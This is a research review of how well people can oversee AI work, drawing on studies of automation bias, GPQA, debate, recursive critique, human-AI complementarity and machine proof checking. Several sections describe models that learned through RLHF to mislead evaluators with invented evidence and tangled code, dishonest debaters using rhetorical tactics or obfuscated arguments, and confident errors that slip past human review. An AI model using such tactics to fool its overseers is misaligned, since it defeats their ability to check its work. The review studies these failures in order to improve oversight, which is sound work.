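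Specialists scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician belonged to. The physicians with sound recommendations averaged 85%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73%. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

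These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. In most of these cases the physicians resisted the bad advice or never looked at it, but they were wrong about four times as often as colleagues who had good advice.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but their design can't establish that, because every physician had access to ChatGPT. Suppose physicians would have diagnosed 75% of these cases correctly without help. If good advice raised that to 90% and they ignored bad advice, the two groups would differ by 15 points although nobody had deferred to a wrong answer. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from the harm done by bad advice and how much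 from the lack of good advice. The same objection applies to the mammogram figures, which compare results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones.

Other evidence suggests that poor AI advice can make people less accurate than they would be unaided. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians did worse with a poor AI than with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. An overseer who can't verify a plan might therefore rely on the system most in the cases where independent judgement matters.

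*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in a real clinic, where a chatbot prepared material for physicians before consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had this help from the notes of those who did not, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But if the chatbot was usually right, physicians who copied it would have written much the same notes as those who thought for themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

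In the experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. Someone who checks a system that errs once in 500 cases gets little practice at catching its mistakes and has good reason to trust it, so they could easily be less vigilant than the people in these trials.

### Questions that outsiders could not answer

The physicians were judging problems in their own profession, but many proposals for overseeing advanced AI assume a harder case, in which the system knows more than the person checking it. Several researchers have studied this case using GPQA, a set of 448 science questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people did on it when it was new.

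Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them impossible to solve with a web search. Skilled people from outside the field, with full access to the web, spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for problems that the experts identified afterwards.

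If people either know the right answer or pick one at random, the outsiders' score of 34% means that they knew only about 12% of the answers, even after half an hour of searching. A score of 65% means knowing about 53%.

Of all these trials, this one shows most clearly that people failed because they lacked knowledge. They spent enough time on the questions that inattention was probably not the cause, they had no AI to defer to, and the experts' scores show that the knowledge existed. The questions are not typical, though, because their writers wanted them to be too hard for people with a search engine. Checking an AI's answer may also be easier than answering these questions, since the AI can explain its reasoning.

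GPT-4 scored 39% when the questions came out, and later models have outscored the experts. In the original design, the outsiders stood in for human overseers and the experts for a future AI system. Now the experts are in the overseers' position too, and even they disagreed with the official answer about a third of the time.

Some reports compare AI systems with people on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so human scores on it exaggerate the gap between experts and outsiders.

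### Training a model to win approval

An explanation helps a supervisor only if bad explanations look worse than good ones. Bowkis and colleagues argued that training on human approval would remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the rest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had earlier tried to measure such an effect with real people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

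People checked a language model's output in two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

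Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic substitutes for human verdicts, because asking people throughout training would have cost too much. For the reading task, they tried two programs, one trained to predict how people judged similar arguments and the other trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest of the available tests. They chose this rule to imitate the students, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

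The table gives the share of wrong answers that people approved. For a fair comparison, it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
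| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than the originals, but people approved more of their answers overall. Even with the original models, people accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers in the reading task, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by tossing a coin. Three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words (about 5,000 tokens).

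Less effort doesn't explain the increase. People used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original model and the trained one. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and contained fewer of the obvious slips that the students looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test that the evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

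These tasks were within human knowledge, since people without a time limit had worked out the right answers to the reading questions and written the full tests for the programs. The evaluators mainly lacked time and information. They may also have deferred to a confident argument, but the design gives no way to tell this apart from failing to find the flaw.

### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the reading passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model had too little text to work out the answer. The programs that awarded the reward were not given the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues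 repeated the training, the model chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then retrained with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, in the setting based on chatbot users' preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer showed signs of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on several details of the setup.

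Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the trial with people. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged the dense code that confused the students. However, they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in that task.

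In a reply on the same page, Wen and co-authors stand by their claim. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people too busy to check a long document, and that cutting text short is common in popular training software. This is a poor defence of the claim that standard training produces misleading models, because a developer who noticed such faults would normally fix them. The original paper also did not mention these faults.

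Despite the faults in their training, these models did fool their evaluators more often afterwards, so the measurements of people still hold. The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their rerun suggests that the incentive matters less when a model can find the right answer and the reward depends on the relevant facts. That is encouraging for most present uses, but less so for questions whose answers nobody can check, because the reward then has to depend on how the answer looks, much as it did in the faulty setup.

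*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that a model's approval ratings can rise while its honesty falls. A model trained on human feedback received the top rating for more than 80% of its responses, a large increase. On a benchmark about marketplace advice, it also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. These results measure the model's language, so they don't show how many false claims people would have believed.

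### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

A supervisor may also face an idea that no human expert has had. Researchers can study this in chess, where programs can check the answers. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts that human games did not seem to contain, and kept those that another program could learn. For each concept, they then chose positions in which it determined AlphaZero's move.

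Four leading grandmasters each tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, and finally tried an equal number of new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
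| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

That is 13 of 52 positions before and 24 of 52 afterwards. On the first figure, grandmasters labelling these positions for a correction scheme would have steered AlphaZero away from its own choice three times out of four. The harm might have been small in many positions, because a move can be good without being the best. The positions were also unusual, as the researchers had picked them for their difficulty and for the concept they contained.

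In one example of what the players missed, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the shelter of the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the natural square. In one continuation, this weakness later justified giving up the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked.

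Inattention and deference are unlikely to explain the low first scores, because the players were among the best in the world, studied the positions in depth and did not see AlphaZero's choice until they had answered. Of these trials, this one probably comes nearest to real novelty, though some of the ideas combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. For example, provoking a pawn move with a bishop is an old trick, but the plan that followed was new.

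The improvement is less certain than the initial difficulty. Only four people took part, and no comparison group practised on ordinary positions instead. The later positions may also have been easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before any teaching, but missed its move in a later position based on the same concept.

In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players were still strongly drawn to familiar strategies. In the earlier chess experiments, by contrast, the candidate masters had not seen the better solution at all. A supervisor who lists the right option among several may still pick the one that looks most like past practice.

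Schut and colleagues studied whether people could learn from a program, but did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad. All the lessons came from AlphaZero's real calculations. An overseer also has to reject plans that look brilliant but don't work. Researchers could test this by mixing in equally strange moves that lose, with calculations that hide the refutation, and counting how many the grandmasters accept.

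### Research ideas before and after the work

Someone usually has to carry out a research idea to find out whether it is good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out 43 ideas for getting better results from language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

An earlier study had collected experts' ratings of the written ideas. Si and colleagues then assigned each idea at random to a researcher interested in its topic, who spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers and code. Reviewers did not know at either stage whether an idea came from a person or the AI. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

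| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI's ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ones. Afterwards they scored slightly lower, although with 43 projects that difference could be chance. The evidence that their ratings fell is much stronger, and they fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures.

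Reviewers of the proposals could not know how the experiments would turn out, and several wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods were no better than simple alternatives, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had seldom mentioned. But the results of the human ideas were just as unknown at the start, and their ratings mostly held up, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

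The gap may arise because reviewers rely on signs of quality that work for human proposals but fail for AI ones. A researcher who proposes an ambitious study with native speakers of several languages has probably thought about how to pay for it. The AI proposed such studies freely, and in six of its 24 projects the people doing the work replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions, so this sign can explain only a small part of the gap, but there may be others like it. Based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we would expect reviewers to have trouble judging AI proposals, because they have had little chance to learn which features of those proposals go with success.

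The reviewers did not know which ideas were the AI's, so they could not have been deferring to a machine. Inattention is hard to rule out in the first round of reviews, but it would produce this pattern only if careless reading favoured the AI's ideas. People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea, compared with 113 hours for each human idea, but reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

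The first reviewers were, on average, too favourable to the AI's ideas. Their ratings also only weakly predicted which individual ideas would do well. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the final scores are weak evidence about the quality of current systems' ideas. The overrating may persist, because a later system could produce better ideas and still write proposals that look better than they are. It is therefore better for a designer to test an idea in a small trial, wherever possible, before asking experts whether it is good.

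### Do human gates make AI research reliable?

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents carry out complete studies using four large health and population datasets. In 100 runs, the agents worked alone throughout. In another 100, fixed computer code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Three experts, who did not know which arrangement had produced each study, found at least one critical failure in 72% of the runs by agents alone and 16% of the runs with fixed code and human approval.

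The difference is large, but it combines the effects of the people and the fixed code. Zhu and colleagues ran 80 further studies to separate the two effects.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs. In total, 13 of the 40 runs with human approval failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without it. The difference is promising but could be due to chance.

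How the researchers counted failures matters more. If the person refused to publish a flawed study, they counted the run as a success because the flaw had gone no further. In the arrangement without people, nobody could refuse, so every flawed study counted as a failure. By this measure, a person who refused to publish every study would have a failure rate of zero.

Refusals seem to account for a good part of the improvement. In the 100 main runs with people, the reviewers judged that 35 lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures of any kind. At least 19 runs therefore lacked such a method and still counted as successes, presumably because someone had stopped them. Stopping bad studies is a large part of an overseer's job, but to judge an overseer we also need to know how many sound studies they refused.

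The arrangement worked well in one case. The agents wanted to estimate the effect of a Chinese rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural people with urban people. This method requires the two groups to have followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a test in the fixed code showed that they had not. The agents played the problem down in early drafts and took it more seriously in later rounds of review, and in the end the person refused to publish. With a clear statistical test to rely on, that person was in a far better position than the reviewers who had to guess whether an untried idea would work.

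The largest improvement came on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate was 88% without people checking the output and 16% with them. Zhu and colleagues chose these data because language models had probably seen little of them in training, and a search of medical literature found only two mentions of the dataset. The study did not measure how familiar the registers were to the people checking the output, so the result does not show that people oversee well in unfamiliar territory. Someone who knows Chinese population history well could find the registers routine.

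Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe how long people spent on each decision, what they looked at, or whether different people would have decided differently. The study therefore can't show whether people approved flawed papers because of inattention, deference or missing knowledge. Researchers could find out by giving the same mixture of sound and flawed papers to several people, only some of whom know the data, and counting both the flawed papers they approve and the sound ones they reject.

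## Trials of methods that help people judge work beyond their competence

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge work that they could not judge unaided. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name limited expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside problems such as limited attention and contested values. Researchers have tried to compensate for limited expertise by, for example, giving the supervisor an opposing argument to read or asking the supervisor an easier question. The work is still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable-oversight protocol in production.

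### Two AI systems and a judge

In most trials of debate, the method that Irving's proposal builds on, the designers give two AI systems a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each. The systems, usually copies of the same model, argue for about three rounds, and then a person reads the transcript and picks an answer. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, an honest debater can point to the exact flaw in the other side's case, and the judge has to assess only that flaw.

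Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. The experimenters have it argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In the early trials, the debaters' only expertise was access to a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared human debaters with AI ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and science-fiction stories. The debaters could quote the story, and software verified each quotation.

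Later trials dealt with facts about the world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few people know much about. Each judge read only one debate, and about half started with a false general belief about their topic.

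| Trial | Correct without help | Correct with a single adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

In the last three trials, a judge who tossed a coin would have been right 50% of the time.

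The judges' score of 88% is impressive, because people who could read the stories scored about 89% on the same kind of question. But the judges lacked information more than competence, and verified quotations gave them that information. Verified quotations from a surgical textbook would be less help to a judge who had never studied surgery.

In the COVID-19 trial, when a single adviser argued for a false answer against a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Judges' confidence was also less accurate with a single adviser, with a squared-error score of 0.335 compared with 0.231 after debate. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25.

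The newest result is weaker than its headline claim. The judges who read debates happened to start at 41% accuracy, below chance, so part of their improvement may be a return towards the average. They finished nine points ahead of the judges with a single adviser, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the gap could be luck. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers also used as a judge, answered 85% of the questions correctly before it read any debate. That comparison is a little unfair to the human judges, because the researchers had made sure about half of them were misinformed. Still, it is hard to see why a designer would want the human judges' verdicts when a cheap model is so much more accurate.

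Combining judges' votes helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and counted their votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% before debate to 63% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

### What a dishonest debater could exploit

A debater that learns to win might learn to persuade rather than inform. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, with 369 people judging debates about detective stories. Rhetorical tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only tactics that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average tactic probably has a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would similarly select for tactics that work.

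Khan and colleagues had found that, with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive led to more correct verdicts, while making a single adviser more persuasive led to fewer. This is compatible with the less hopeful result from Liu and colleagues, who gave the tactics to only one side. Khan and colleagues improved both debaters equally, and the one arguing for the correct answer gained more. Debate may therefore need equally persuasive opponents, which are easier to arrange with two copies of one model than with two different systems.

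Speaking order mattered even more in the detective stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A designer can deal with this by showing half the judges the arguments in the opposite order.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a harder, theoretical problem called "obfuscated arguments", which are dishonest arguments that are easy to produce but that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. For example, if a proof of a thousand steps leads to a false conclusion, the honest debater knows that some step must be wrong but can't find it, and so has nothing to show the judge. Irving's assumption that people err on at most a fraction ε of small questions does not help, because nobody knows which small question to ask. The paper offers a debate protocol with a guarantee, but only for problems that are stable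 enough in a technical sense.

The critic in a debate also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In tests with AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped when the critic had this advantage and the judge checked the critic's claims.

### Comparing a method with simply believing the AI

A judge can easily be more accurate than a single adviser that is wrong half the time. Real AI systems normally argue for the answer they rate as most likely, and that answer is often right. If a system is right 75% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will be too. A method that raises people's accuracy from 60% to 70% would beat the adviser that is wrong half the time but still do worse than always accepting this system's answer.

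Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should use this tougher comparison, and they apply the idea to a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people chatted with a language model about hard exam questions, and the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, which looked like successful oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people who got a factual question right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers), and that those who sent none did best. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

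A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 47.5% alone, and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores 60%, the same as the model alone.

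The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people used. The new experiments are more direct. In one, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about questions that it answered correctly 75% of the time. They scored 69%, or 73% if they also saw an AI-written argument for each answer.

In the other trial, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of guiding questions written by GPT-4 for their research. The people with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no gain over accepting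 its answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer, which was weak evidence because they often didn't know where to look. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

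This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues point out that their methods were simple and that their results are weak evidence about longer debates. Their worry about confirmation bias is harder to dismiss when the judge knows in advance what the system will claim. Someone asked whether a widely trusted AI system is safe already knows what the system will say, and probably knows which answer their employer would prefer.

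### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

Instead of judging a debate, a supervisor can read an AI-written critique of the work. If the critique is too hard to judge, another system can critique it, much as a senior manager reads an assessment of a report instead of the report.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates. The table gives the results for difficult school mathematics questions and a Qwen model that was better at them than most participants.

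| What people saw besides the question | People correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| Two AI answers | 69% |
| Also two AI critiques of the answers | 70% |
| Also two AI critiques of the critiques | 66% |

The model's own answers were right 63% of the time, so people contributed something of their own. Most of their improvement came from seeing the answers, though, and the last level may have led them to get about three more questions out of 64 wrong. Two of the other three combinations of model and subject for which the paper gives full results show the same small drop at the last level.

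When people wrote all the answers and critiques for an easier set of mathematics questions, accuracy kept rising, from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94%. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI critiques contained little new information. The model was about equally accurate in its answers, its critiques and its critiques of critiques, so a person who read the later critiques mostly saw the same mistakes again.

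### Giving each case to whoever is more reliable

In debate and critique, a person still decides every question. A designer could instead use people only where they do better than an AI rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate.

An AI rater with a search engine judged the accuracy of every sentence 50 times. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence. If 45 of the 50 attempts called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 90%. The researchers accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

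The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and the two combined 89.3%. In the combination, people decided only 280 of the sentences and were right on 71% of them, compared with 61% for the AI. Their accuracy on these sentences rose to 85% when they could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had collected, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate on the sentences that the AI had misjudged.

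This is one of the clearest successes for any method of assisted oversight, though a modest one. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. Several rounds later, the pool of raters had become better at the task unaided, and showing them quotations as evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing these more practised raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

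The AI rater's confident mistakes matter most for oversight. The published percentages imply that it misjudged about 236 sentences, of which only about 111 were among the 280 that people saw. The AI was confident about the other 125, so people never saw them, and better human raters could not have caught the mistakes.

The arrangement therefore depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and on harder tasks it often isn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions about factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and dividing the work by confidence was only 0.4 percentage points better than using the AI alone.

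A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used tasks closer to real oversight, including spotting lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. In total, 416 people answered 3,957 questions. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time, but they often got different questions wrong. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

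The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model, but did not find a way to tell when to rely on the people and when to rely on the model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points worse than always using either the people or the model, whichever was better overall.

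AI help also seemed to remove some of the differences between people and the AI that made people useful. Without help, people were right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but with three candidate answers from Sonnet to choose from, they were right on only 21%. They recognised 90% of unsafe agent plans unaided, but only 81–85% with AI help. This was not a controlled comparison, so something else may have contributed. Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the questions that the AI got right, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the change.

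A designer can learn when to trust people only from cases with known answers, and a new kind of situation has no such cases. The AI's consistency is a poor substitute, because a system trained by supervisors who all brake on ice will recommend braking 50 times out of 50, even if that is the wrong response. Sending people a random sample of the AI's confident cases, as well as the doubtful ones, would at least give some idea of how many confident mistakes were getting through.

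### Asking a specialist only what is wrong

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not in the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use answers that only rule something out to estimate an AI system's accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients, and each case has four possible diagnoses, one each for the heart, lungs, gut and nerves. For each patient, the designers pick a specialist in one of these four fields at random and ask only whether the diagnosis in that field is correct. A "yes" gives them the right answer, and a "no" rules out one diagnosis. After a "no", they check whether the AI chose the diagnosis that was ruled out.

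Let A be the AI's unknown accuracy, and let q be the share of "no" cases in which the AI avoided the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out. If the AI is right, it always avoids it. If the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so the AI avoids the ruled-out one two times in three. Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3, which gives A = 3q − 2.

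With K options instead of four, the formula is A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If specialists answer "no" 100 times and the AI had chosen the ruled-out diagnosis in 10 of those cases, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 70%. Each error that a specialist exposes counts as three errors in total, so 10 exposed errors imply 30.

The easier question requires more answers. To get the same precision, designers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers as full diagnoses, or about 3.9 times as many here. With only 100 "no" answers, the margin of error around the 70% is about 18 points either way.

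Yin and colleagues report accurate estimates on medical and financial question sets, and they used the estimates to improve AI agents. The method suits the problem of unfamiliar states unusually well because every specialist judges only familiar material. But it assumes the specialists are right, and it magnifies their mistakes as well as the AI's.

Suppose that 5 of the 100 "no" answers are wrong because specialists failed to recognise unusual diseases in their own fields. If these mistakes are independent of the AI's, the expected number of clashes rises from 10 to 13, and an AI that is 70% accurate appears to be 61% accurate. If the specialists instead fail on cases that the AI also got wrong, the expected number falls to about 8.3 and the AI appears to be 75% accurate, so shared mistakes would make it look better than it is.

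The method also works only if the specialist is chosen at random. If a hospital asked whoever could most easily say no, specialists would mostly rule out diagnoses that the AI would never have considered, and the AI would look almost perfect. Even when everything works, the result is an average over many cases, so it can help a designer decide whether to use a system at all, but not help a supervisor decide whether to approve the plan on the screen.

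### Letting people decline to answer

Many of these difficulties would shrink if people said when they did not know. The debate trials give a rough idea of how well this might work, because the judges rated their confidence and the researchers could afterwards discard the verdicts the judges were unsure of.

Carro and colleagues found that 61% of judges' verdicts after debate were correct. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct. The others must have been correct only about 56% of the time, so judges had some sense of when they were guessing. But keeping only the confident verdicts meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the total. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate between people were right 88% of the time. Judges this overconfident would too seldom decline to give a verdict. Psychologists have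 found similar overconfidence in many kinds of expert.

Letting people abstain differs slightly from discarding their verdicts afterwards, because people who can say "I don't know" have to weigh the consequences for themselves. The rules often discourage abstaining. Jain and colleagues offered raters the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a mistake, so raters always had reason to guess instead.

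A designer who wants honest abstentions has to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This works only if someone eventually finds out which answers were wrong, so the rule is hardest to apply where feedback is scarce.

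People sometimes recognise the limits of their competence and answer anyway. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written criticisms of papers in the Nature family of journals. In some comments on criticisms that counted as correct, the scientist first admitted to not being an expert in the analysis, then said that "this critique seems reasonable". A scheme that recorded only the verdict would lose this warning unless it also asked separately whether the question lay within the scientist's field. Scientists may find that easier to answer honestly than a question about confidence.

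When people abstain in a correction scheme like DAgger, the learner must still act in the states they leave unlabeled. If people abstain mainly in unfamiliar states, the training data will be thinnest where the learner most needs guidance. Abstention is therefore most useful when it triggers another step, such as a call to a specialist or a default action that is safe and easy to reverse.

### Checking by machine

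For some work, no person has to judge the details. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer check them. A small core program tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a person or an AI system wrote it and however long or persuasive it is. It would therefore reject a long argument with one hidden flaw, which could defeat an honest debater.

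The classification of finite simple groups shows how much work computer checking can save. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, which hardly anyone could check in full. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the proof. The agents had also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

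People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For the classification, this includes reading the definitions of "simple group" and of each family on the list. If the definition of one family were accidentally broad enough to include every simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove but worthless, and the computer would still accept it.

Ordinary-looking symbols can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A reader who doesn't know this could approve a statement that doesn't mean what it seems to.

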